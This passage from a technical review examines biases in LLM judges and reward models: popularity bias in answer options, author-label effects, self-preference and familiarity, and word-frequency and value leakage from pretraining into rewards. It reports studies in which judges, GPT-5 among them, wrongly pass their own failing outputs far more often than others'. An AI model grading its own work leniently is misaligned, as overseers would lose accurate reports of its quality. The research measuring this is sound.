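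The reverse version is also only partly reversed, which makes it a weaker control. Most right answers are obscure, so there were often too few wrong answers that were even more obscure, and those questions kept their random options. If every wrong option had been less popular than the right answer, a model could never have chosen a more popular one. On MuSiQue, however, the chosen option was on average 0.026 more popular than the right answer.

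The larger commercial models provide better evidence of a popularity effect. On MuSiQue, scores fell when the popular trap replaced random options, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70.1% to 64.5% for o1-mini. Claude and Gemini also scored about two points higher in the reverse version than with random options. A popularity bias would produce this pattern, although the wrong options may also have become more believable. The open models' average on the same questions rose slightly, from 35.3% to 36.9%.

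The distribution of errors among the wrong options could help separate these explanations. The paper's measure of popular choices should help, because it counts how often a model picks one of the two most popular options. In the popular trap, a model with no preference among the wrong options would make two thirds of its errors on those two options. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was wrong 68.9% of the time, so without a preference it would have picked them in 46% of all its choices. The reported figure is 66.0%, which, taken literally, means that it chose the remaining wrong option only 2.9% of the time.

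However, Falcon-7B has the same pattern. Its accuracy was 26.1%, close to guessing. It supposedly chose one of the two most popular options 70.7% of the time, which leaves 3.2% for the third wrong option. A model that is nearly guessing should not avoid one wrong option while choosing the even less popular right answer a quarter of the time. The measure probably counts almost every wrong option as popular, which would make the 66% little more than an error rate. The paper doesn't report errors by popularity rank.

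The "None of the above" version gives a rough estimate of how much models favour well-known names. Models chose the very popular name 34% of the time, the two obscure names 55% combined, and the correct option, "None of the above", 11%. With no preference among the three names, each would have received about 29.7%, so the famous name gained about four percentage points. Part of that gain may reflect believability, since GPT-4o rated popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible (a correlation of about 0.2). The models' reluctance to choose "None of the above" is a separate and larger problem.

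*Does Question Really Matter?* also points to a small effect. It removed the questions from multiple-choice tests and found that many models still did much better than chance from the options alone. This bias was strongly related to data contamination (test questions leaking into the training data), while the popularity and position of the answers had relatively minor effects.

### Does PopDebias remove a prior?

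PopDebias treats popularity as a prior and reduces the probability of popular options:

corrected P(i) ∝ P(i) × [1 − b × Pop(i) / maximum Pop]

Here Pop(i) is the popularity of option i, and b sets the strength of the correction for each question. A small regression predicts b from the options' popularity and the model's confidence. Its training target is how much more popular the model's choice is than the right answer, measured on a labelled sample (10% of the questions by default). A further step moves all the probabilities towards 25%, which reduces overconfidence without changing the ranking of the options.

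In the paper's worked example, b is 0.732 and C is the right answer.

| Option | Popularity | Original probability | Multiplier | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 40% | 0.268 | 22% |
| B | 0.60 | 25% | 0.523 | 27% |
| C | 0.35 | 20% | 0.722 | 30% |
| D | 0.40 | 15% | 0.682 | 21% |

These are the corrected probabilities before the final step. The model originally gave A twice the probability of C, but the correction reverses their order because A is far more popular.

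PopDebias raised average accuracy by 31.9 percentage points in the popular trap, where the right answer is always the least popular option. A program that always picked that option would score 100% without reading the question. PopDebias pushes models towards the same rule, and the strength of its correction can be tuned on the labelled sample.

In the clearest case, Falcon-7B's accuracy in the popular trap rose from 26.5% to 76.2%, averaged over the four datasets. Removing a prior can only uncover knowledge that the model's probabilities already contain, and a model that scores close to chance has shown little such knowledge. Most of the gain must therefore come from the popularity scores revealing the answer.

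The gains in the other versions fit this explanation. PopDebias added 22.1 points in the gradient version, where the right answer is again the least popular. It added 7.2 points with random options, where the right answer is often obscure, and only 2.5 in the reverse version. A fair test would use questions in which the right answer is equally likely to have each popularity rank, so that popularity gives no clue to the answer. Without such a test, using the method in a judge is risky because it would penalise an answer for naming something famous, even when that answer is correct.

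### Labels that name or rate the author

A judge may also see who wrote the text it is judging. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations (2025)* changed the author labels on texts and found that the name "Claude" raised scores regardless of who had written the text, while "Gemini" lowered them. Claude's scores for its own text fell by 28 points when the text was labelled "Gemini". Word frequency is an unlikely explanation, since "Gemini" is also a star sign and a NASA programme, and nothing suggests it is much rarer than "Claude". The models' reputations are a more likely cause.

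Newer judges react less on average, but their reactions are hard to predict. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four unpublished documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename varied, naming no author, a person (Sergey or Chen) or an AI model. Each model scored each document 152 times under each filename, giving 10,944 scores. Compared with filenames that named Sergey or no author, those naming an AI model raised Sonnet's average score by 0.12 and lowered Sol's by 0.09 and Argon's by 0.20.

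The effects on single documents were larger and sometimes reversed from one document to another. Sonnet scored the same book section 0.85 points higher under one filename than under another. Argon gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" on an exam answer but 0.35 points less on the book section. A simple preference for common names can't explain this reversal, because "Chen" is equally common in both cases. The judge must somehow be combining the name with the content.

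A fixed correction for each name would leave much of the label bias in place, because the bias varies between documents. Popov estimated that only 19% of the label bias in Sonnet's scores was the same across documents, compared with 57% for Sol and 62% for Argon. These estimates are rough because they come from four documents.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges favoured work labelled as their own, an effect that the fame of a name cannot explain because the prompts named no model. Ten judges rated sets of 20 story elements on a seven-point scale. All the sets came from the same pool of 200 ready-made sentences, so they contained no trace of a model's writing style. The prompt described each set either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and the researchers matched the sets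 for quality using the judges' earlier blind scores. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on average than sets labelled as another model's, and who had really chosen the set made almost no difference. All ten judges showed a bias in this direction.

Chae and colleagues also cite earlier work in which judges most preferred text attributed to an expert, followed by a human, a language model, and an unknown author. This ranking matches authority better than word frequency, because "human" is more common than "expert".

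Labels that contain a verdict can have much larger effects. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had four models rate plans for defending computer systems against attack, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent). Each plan was a choice of security measures within a budget, and the researchers calculated the best possible plan from a map of the attacker's routes. They then changed the label on one plan at a time.

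| Plan | Label | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | "optimal defender" | +0.98 |
| Poor | "optimal defender" | +1.68 |
| Best | "poor" | −0.44 |

The poor plan's score rose from 1.76 to 3.44, and in 26% of cases it beat the score that the best plan had received without a label. When the researchers removed the question about risk reduction from the prompt and replaced verbal grades with numerical scores, the mislabelled plan won 71% of the time. But swapping the names of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok among their plans changed a judge's score for the plan carrying its own name by 0.0 on average.

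The scores moved in the direction implied by the words' meaning. "Poor" lowered scores, although it is a more common English word than "optimal". In ordinary use, a judge might be right to give such a label some weight, since it could come from someone who knows the plan, but it is wrong to let the label override the evidence in the prompt.

### What anonymising removes

Replacing authors' names with neutral labels removes the effects of a name's reputation, its associations with gender and race, and how common it is. Malacaria and Zhang did this in their main evaluation, calling the plans "defender_A" to "defender_H". Such labels can introduce the letter and order biases described earlier, so a tester should shuffle them. The tester should also treat every text the same way, because in Popov's experiment a file with a person's name scored higher than one with no name.

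Anonymising leaves an author's style intact, so a judge may still favour its own writing. It also leaves in any words for nationality, religion or gender, which may affect a reward model's scores.

Some names carry information that the judge needs. Malacaria and Zhang tested this by replacing the names of security measures, such as "MFA" (multi-factor authentication), with labels such as "control_1". The judges were still told how effective each measure was and which of the attacker's routes it blocked. The best plan's average score barely changed, from 4.82 to 4.77, and the poor plan's rose from 1.76 to 1.82.

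The judgments became unreliable when the researchers also removed the map of the attacker's routes. The highest score, 5.42, then went to a plan that bought the most effective measures regardless of where they were needed, while the best plan fell to 4.31. The researchers did not test real names without the map, so it is unclear how much the names would have helped, though they probably carry some of the missing information. In a separate experiment, models given only the names of the measures and the size of the map reconstructed the map with an accuracy score of 6.0 out of 10.

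If an author's identity has to stay in the prompt, a tester can score each text under the same several names and average the results. This also deals with name effects that differ between documents, but each extra name requires another call to the judge.

This doesn't work for names that are part of the answer. A judge can't decide whether Marie de' Medici is the right answer without seeing her name. Asking for the relevant facts separately, before any comparison, may help. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, ranking two items by the numbers the model gave for each was consistently more accurate than asking the model directly which was larger.

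## Do judges favour text they find predictable?

A judge can find a whole answer familiar, not just a letter, number or name within it. The judge assigns a probability to every token it reads, and those probabilities are high throughout an answer worded as the judge would have worded it. Three papers in 2024 proposed that judges overrate such answers, and one of them argued that this is why judges tend to prefer their own output. Later tests mostly found that predictability and preference are correlated, but their results differ on how much of the preference predictability explains, and good answers are often predictable too.

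### Measuring predictability

Suppose someone asks what the heart does, and a judge reads two answers that differ in one word. The table shows each token's probability given the question and the tokens before it.

| Answer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Mean log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heart pumps blood | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.63 | 1.9 |
| The heart propels blood | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.7 | −1.64 | 5.2 |

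The mean log-probability is the average of the natural logarithms of the four probabilities. For the first answer it is

(ln 0.5 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.8) / 4 = −0.63

Perplexity is e raised to the negative of the mean log-probability per token, here e^0.63, or 1.9. The word "propels" is correct, but it alone raises the perplexity to 5.2, which means that the judge was on average about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones.

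Low perplexity is different from common wording, because context can make a rare word almost certain. The log-probability of a word w splits into two parts:

log P(w | context) = log p(w) + log [P(w | context) / p(w)]

A word's log-probability is the log of its overall frequency plus what the context adds. If "mitochondrion" makes up one word in a million, its frequency part is −13.8 in natural logs. If the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after "The powerhouse of the cell is the", the context has added 13.7. "Thing" is hundreds of times as common, but the model might give it a probability of only 0.0001 there, which would make its context part negative.

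Stock phrases are both common and predictable. But a judge may also find its own writing predictable because post-training gave it habits that are rare in web text. The main studies of familiarity measure only total predictability, whatever its cause, so they provide at best indirect evidence about the effect of word frequency.

### The familiarity hypothesis

The term "familiarity bias" comes from Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara's *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024). They had GPT-4 rate the SummEval summaries, which human experts had also rated, and measured perplexity with an older OpenAI model. The table shows the average perplexity of the summaries that received each coherence rating (GPT-4 never gave a 1) and of the news articles they summarise.

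| Coherence rating | Summaries, GPT-4 | Summaries, experts | Articles, GPT-4 | Articles, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 7.03 | – | 7.21 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Both GPT-4 and the experts gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, but the trend is much steeper for GPT-4. Some of the difference could come from strictness, because if GPT-4 gave fewer 5s than the experts, its top-rated summaries would be a more select group and would differ more from the average. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of more predictable articles. This trend is harder to dismiss, since a predictable source does not make a summary more coherent and the experts' ratings show no such trend.

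In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) attributed judges' preference for their own text to familiarity. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text should have low perplexity when it acts as the judge. They tested eight judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people voted between answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes for the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

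That figure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs and the other answer in 278. If voters picked the worse answer 5% of the time, GPT-4's answer was actually better in about 100 of those 278 pairs, and GPT-4 was right to choose it.

To test the role of perplexity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given answer in each group. Human votes are a rough control for quality, since a judge's preference is more likely to be justified if people share it. Four of the six open models favoured lower-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Their results were similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer, so these judges seemed to favour their own answers no more than equally predictable answers from other models.

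The explanation fits one of the four models less well. This model, from the OpenAssistant project, favoured predictable text and found its own text more predictable than other models' text, yet had a slightly negative self-preference score. The test also left out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

### A correction based on likelihood

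Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) measured the bias and tried to reduce it in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*. For each text, they calculated how far the judge's score exceeded the human score, with both on the same scale. Their bias score is the Spearman correlation between this excess and the text's log-probability. A score of zero means the judge does not systematically overrate predictable texts.

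On a task of turning structured data into English sentences, the bias score was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5's bias was strongest for relevance (0.43) and weakest for fluency (0.26), which makes sense if predictability is a reasonable sign of fluency but a poor sign of relevance. The measure is imperfect because it uses a text's total log-probability, which falls as the text gets longer, so the score also reflects any length bias. Ohi and colleagues also had to use Llama 2's probabilities instead of GPT-3.5's.

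Their correction shows the judge its own worst mistakes. They rate how strongly each training text illustrates the bias with

|L + U|

where L is the text's log-probability and U is the judge's excess score, both rescaled to average zero. A predictable text that the judge overrated might have L = 0.6 and U = 0.5, giving 1.1. A surprising text that it underrated by as much also gives 1.1, while a predictable text that it underrated gives only 0.1. The eight texts with the highest values go into the judge's prompt, along with their human scores.

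This lowered the bias score from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.17 to 0.02 for Llama 2, compared with a prompt containing eight random examples. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.40 to 0.46 for Llama 2. On a second task, judging corrections of ungrammatical sentences, the changes were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

The better agreement with people may have little to do with predictability. GPT-3.5 improved most on fluency, where the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55, but its bias score for fluency also rose slightly. The examples are cases where the judge's scores differed sharply from people's, so they may simply show it how people use the scale.

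### Newer tests

*Who Judges Matters* tested whether familiarity explains judges' preference for models of their own family. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from all four, but never rated their own text. The study found that the simplest measure of family preference, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mostly reflects answer quality. Qwen looks strongly biased on this measure (+0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004), because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

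A better comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. Yi's answers won 49.7% of comparisons when the Yi model judged them and 42.1% when the other families did, a gain of 7.6 percentage points. Qwen's answers also gained 7.6 points under their own judge, and the gains across all four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Text from the judges' own family was also much easier for them to predict. Its mean log-probability per token was −0.69, against −1.38 for other text, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. In a regression that controlled for quality and length, answers from the judge's own family had 35% higher odds of winning (a coefficient of 0.299). When the researchers also controlled for the difference in log-probability between the two answers, the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, or 12% higher odds.

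This does not show that predictability causes 61% of the family preference, and the study presents the figure as a description for two reasons. A shared taste for certain content could make the answers both more predictable and more appealing. Coefficients in this kind of regression can also change when a new variable is added, even if that variable explains none of the original effect. The study measured predictability from only the first 400 characters of each answer.

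Rubric grading gives weaker support to the hypothesis. In Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, judges decided whether answers met specific yes-or-no criteria. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the program either passes or fails, so the researchers could check the verdicts by running the code. They measured self-preference as a ratio:

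how often the judge wrongly passes its own failures / how often it wrongly passes unrelated models' failures

If predictability fully explained self-preference, the ratio would be about 1 among equally predictable answers. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The judges' own outputs rarely fell in the other quarters, so the ratios there are unreliable.

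The LiveCodeBench result suggests that something besides predictability is involved. But a quarter of the data is a broad group, and the judges' own programs may still have been the most predictable ones in it. The HealthBench results provide little evidence either way. The nine judges in this analysis averaged a ratio of about 0.99 across all outputs, so there was no overall self-preference to explain.

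Pombal and colleagues found a larger difference when they asked the judges which outputs were their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. Recognition may cause the leniency, but a judge might also be more likely to claim a program as its own if it looks correct to the judge.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Fairness or Fluency?* whether perplexity explains why judges often prefer answers in English. Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, one in English and the other in another language. For M-Prometheus-14B, an open multilingual judge, the correlation between the difference in log perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Some of this correlation may reflect knowledge rather than bias,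 since a model that has learned the right answer should also assign it lower perplexity.

Adding the answer's language to the regression improved its predictions, most of all for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. At the same perplexity, the judge still gave lower scores to answers in rarer languages. This could be a frequency effect at the level of whole languages, but models also understand these languages less well. The perplexity figures are also noisy, because GPT-4.1 first reworded each answer to match the judge's usual phrasing and the researchers could not check all the rewording by hand. Such noise makes perplexity look less important than it is.

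*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model favours predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If judges simply favoured text that resembled their own output, post-training should have strengthened that preference too.

### Is predictable text simply better?

The main objection to correcting for predictability is that predictability, like common wording, can be a sign of quality. Garbled sentences and factual slips, for example, are hard to predict. The SummEval experts also gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research in which quality was lower for both the least and the most predictable text.

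A correction should therefore remove only the excess. Suppose that raising an answer's mean log-probability by 1 adds 0.8 to a judge's log-odds of preferring it, but only 0.5 to those of careful human raters. If the human raters are right, the judge overrates predictable answers by 0.3. Removing the whole 0.8 would make it underrate them by 0.5, a larger error than the original.

Estimating the excess requires an independent measure of quality. Human ratings are the usual choice, but in preference data human raters also favour familiar text, a pattern that earlier work cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* calls typicality bias. If a judge and a human rater share this bias, comparing their scores will not reveal it.

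### Comparing a judge with gold judges

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used other models to control for quality. Let δ be the difference in quality between a judge's own answer and a rival's, and let b be the judge's bias towards its own answer, both in log-odds. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer with probability σ(δ), and the biased judge does so with probability σ(δ + b). Their measure, the DBG score, is the average difference:

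DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The estimate of σ(δ) comes from the votes of three "gold" judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Their verdicts matched those of human annotators on 74 of the 100 pairs checked.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with those of gold judges can show that an apparent bias towards its own answers isn't real. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave them 50.0%. The gold judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so by their standard Qwen slightly underrated itself.

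DBG scores from different pairs of models are hard to compare because this bias, like any prior, changes the win rate less when the quality gap is large.

A more serious problem is that poor judging can look like self-preference. The DBG score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B, both against Llama-3.1-70B. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. But suppose the 0.5B model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time. If it cannot tell good answers from bad and chooses at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time, and its DBG score will be 42 points without any self-preference.

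### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control to separate self-preference from poor judging. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the reference, and measured how likely the judge was to choose that one. The difference between the two probabilities is their measure of self-preference.

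| Judge | Task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU exam questions | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU exam questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

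Qwen2.5-0.5B chose the worse answer about half the time regardless of who had written it, as a judge choosing at random would. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, but the remainder varied widely. On MMLU, it grew with each increase in Qwen2.5 model size, though the figure for the largest model is based on only 50 questions.

A shared mistake could explain the remaining excess. A model that wrongly answers B will repeat the mistake when judging, so it will approve B and reject another model's wrong answer C. Roytburg and colleagues checked this using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise.

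The test is less informative about predictability. A judge that favours any predictable text will also favour a predictable answer by another model, and the subtraction removes that part of the bias. The small remainder is compatible with a large bias towards predictable text, as long as the judge found the replacement answers about as predictable as its own.

Newer models can have a much stronger self-preference, even on tasks with a checkable answer. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often as unrelated models' failures. GPT-5's few bugs may be unusually subtle, so the researchers also looked only at tests that both its program and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 12.8). Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so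 GPT-5 may have repeated its own misunderstanding when it judged its code. The researchers had no perplexity data for GPT-5, so they couldn't test whether familiarity played a role.

### Changing the wording but not the content

Testing whether predictability itself sways a judge requires changing predictability while keeping quality the same, as *Who Judges Matters* recommends. Chen and colleagues came close when they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score against Llama-3.1-70B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points with an "attractive" style, and Qwen2.5-7B's score against Qwen2.5-72B fell from 8.4 to 5.9 with a humorous style.

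This suggests that wording contributes to self-preference, since the rewriting was meant to keep the content unchanged. But a single strong writer may also have narrowed the quality gap between the two models' answers, for example by fixing clumsy sentences in the weaker one. A smaller gap would reduce the DBG score of a judge that chooses partly at random, even if it had no preference for its own style. The perplexity of the answers before and after rewriting was not reported, so the experiment cannot show how much the score depends on predictability.

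The test of common and rare wording described earlier would be more direct if the tester also recorded the judge's perplexity for each version. Some pairs should differ in perplexity but not in word frequency, and others the reverse. A judge with a general familiarity bias would favour the lower-perplexity version in the first kind of pair, while one that favours common words themselves would choose the version with more common words in the second. Measuring perplexity requires access to the judge's probabilities for text it reads, which the GPT-4 and GPT-5 studies lacked.

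## Do reward models inherit word frequency from pretraining?

Reward models inherit some biases from their base models, and in tests with one-word answers, most of them gave common words higher rewards. It is unproven that this preference for common words comes from the base models, because preference data can also teach a model to reward familiar text.

A developer turns a language model into a reward model by adding a final layer that outputs the reward. If this layer replaces the prediction head, any word-frequency information stored in that head is lost. The layers below remain, including components such as the token frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found, so a frequency-driven prior could still affect the reward.

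### Scoring every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method, called exhaustive token search, always finds a model's highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. It covers about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2, including word fragments, code and emoji. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard.

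The models' highest-scoring answers differed widely. Of two models from the same developer, the one based on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and the one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Llama-based model's lowest scores went mostly to fragments of code, but "homosexuals" got the second-lowest score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups score badly because they often appear in the rejected answers in safety training data.

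Frequency alone does not determine the reward, since the Gemma-based model's top ten included "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. To look for a weaker effect, the researchers tested whether more common words earned higher rewards, using a published list of word frequencies in written and spoken English. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant effect in favour of common words.

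| Question | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The control for sentiment matters because positive words may be more common in English than negative ones. A positive word is usually a better answer to "best", so common words could earn higher rewards there just because they are positive. For "worst", the good answers are negative words. If those are rarer, sentiment partly masks the frequency effect, which would explain why the count rises from 7 to 8 after the control.

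### How strong is the evidence for a frequency effect?

The result for "worst" is the most convincing, because a link between common words and positive meanings cannot explain it. The other two rows are weaker evidence. The questions using "best" and "greatest" are almost the same, and the models' rewards for the two were highly correlated, yet the counts after the control were 2 and 5, so the effect may be close to the smallest the test can detect. The control probably also reduced the number of words in the analysis, since only words in a sentiment dictionary have a rating.

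The counts also don't measure how large the effect is. The ten models are not independent tests, because they come from five developers and two families of base model, and some are versions of the same product.

Common and rare words differ in more than sentiment. "Family" and "life" may be common because people care about them, which also makes them good answers. People's own rankings would be a better control. Christian, Kirk and colleagues had such rankings for about 7,500 things and concepts, based on 1.8 million pairwise choices by visitors to a website. They used the rankings to measure how closely reward models agreed with people overall, but not to test the frequency effect. Agreement was moderate, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.29 (1 means identical rankings).

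Scores for one-word answers are also a poor guide to scores for ordinary answers. Choosing a rarer word changes the entire content of a one-word answer, whereas replacing "use" with "utilise" in a 300-word answer changes very little and leaves the reward model plenty of other material to assess. Reward models also learn mainly from longer answers, so their scores for single tokens may be less reliable.

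The same paper searched for high-scoring longer answers by repeatedly swapping tokens. Many of the best results were ungrammatical. One began "Perception disqualified no universal best thing ever" and scored 9.3, while the worst strings of code scored about −16. A language model would give the ungrammatical answer a very low probability, so other features can evidently outweigh any preference for probable text that the reward model inherits from its base model.

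### Values inherited from the base model

The evidence that reward models inherit other kinds of bias is stronger. In the token search, the choice of base model alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using the same ten models and 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing. They used a psychological dictionary of words for agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family").

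For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

The same split appeared in the next-token probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave these words. It appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so it predates preference training.

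To rule out differences in preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from the two instruction-tuned models, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, then held roughly steady. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and mitigating it seemed to require about 100,000 pairs.

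More training data did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the other two remained after training on about 100,000 pairs. Two existing reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developer had kept the original prediction head and used a training method that preserves the model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. The researchers' own models may also have kept more of the base model than usual, because the researchers trained them with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

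These experiments show that pretraining can affect the reward, but word frequency does not explain the agency and communion results. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than Gemma-based models did. A preference for common words would push a word's rank in the same direction whatever the question, so the difference between the models must come mostly from the context.

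The frequency effect in the 2025 study had the same direction for all three questions. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that it may carry over from the base model, but they did not trace it to one. The later study makes it possible to trace the effect because its reward models were published as snapshots from different stages of training. If the effect comes from pretraining, it should probably be strongest in the earliest snapshots and weaken with more preference data.

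### The reward implied by two language models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues also compared base models by treating the difference between two of them as a reward. The method comes from the mathematics of training with a reward model. Developers usually want the trained model π to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point, the reference model π_ref. They therefore maximise

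average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and β sets the size of the penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y with reward r(x, y), the best solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + c(x)

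The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The formula works for any two language models that can assign probabilities to the same answers, even if neither came from the other. It gives the implicit reward, which is the reward that would turn the first model into the second.

This raw log-ratio can be misleading for very improbable tokens. In the made-up example below, β is 1, and a nonsense token has the highest implicit reward even though neither model would ever produce it.

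| Token | First model | Second model | Implicit reward | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 | −0.31 |
| Freedom | 0.10 | 0.50 | +1.61 | +0.48 |
| Nonsense token | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | +6.91 | almost 0 |

The researchers solved this by multiplying each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, as in the last column. To check the method, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority. Those words then had the ten highest weighted scores.

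With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, out of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. But the implicit reward describes how two language models differ, and a reward model built from either one may not reproduce it.

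### What a leak would do in training

If some of the base model's log-probability does leak into the reward, training can amplify it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, work this out for a reward of the form

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here u is the real quality of the answer and α is the size of the leak. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(x, y) / β)

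The reference model's probability now enters in two ways. The 1 in the exponent comes from the penalty for moving away from that model, and α/β comes from the leak in the reward. A smaller β strengthens the reward, and the leak with it.

Suppose two words are equally good answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, or odds of 4 to 1. If α/β is 0.5, training raises the odds to the power 1.5, which makes them 8 to 1, or probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.11. These numbers are illustrative, since no study has measured α/β for word frequency in a real reward model. The table shows the effect of other values.

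| α/β | Less likely word, starting at 20% | Less likely word, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 0.63% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 0.01% |

The leak also increases the quality advantage that a less likely word needs to match the more likely word's probability. In the example with odds of 4 to 1, the required advantage is 1.39β without the leak and 2.08β when α/β is 0.5.

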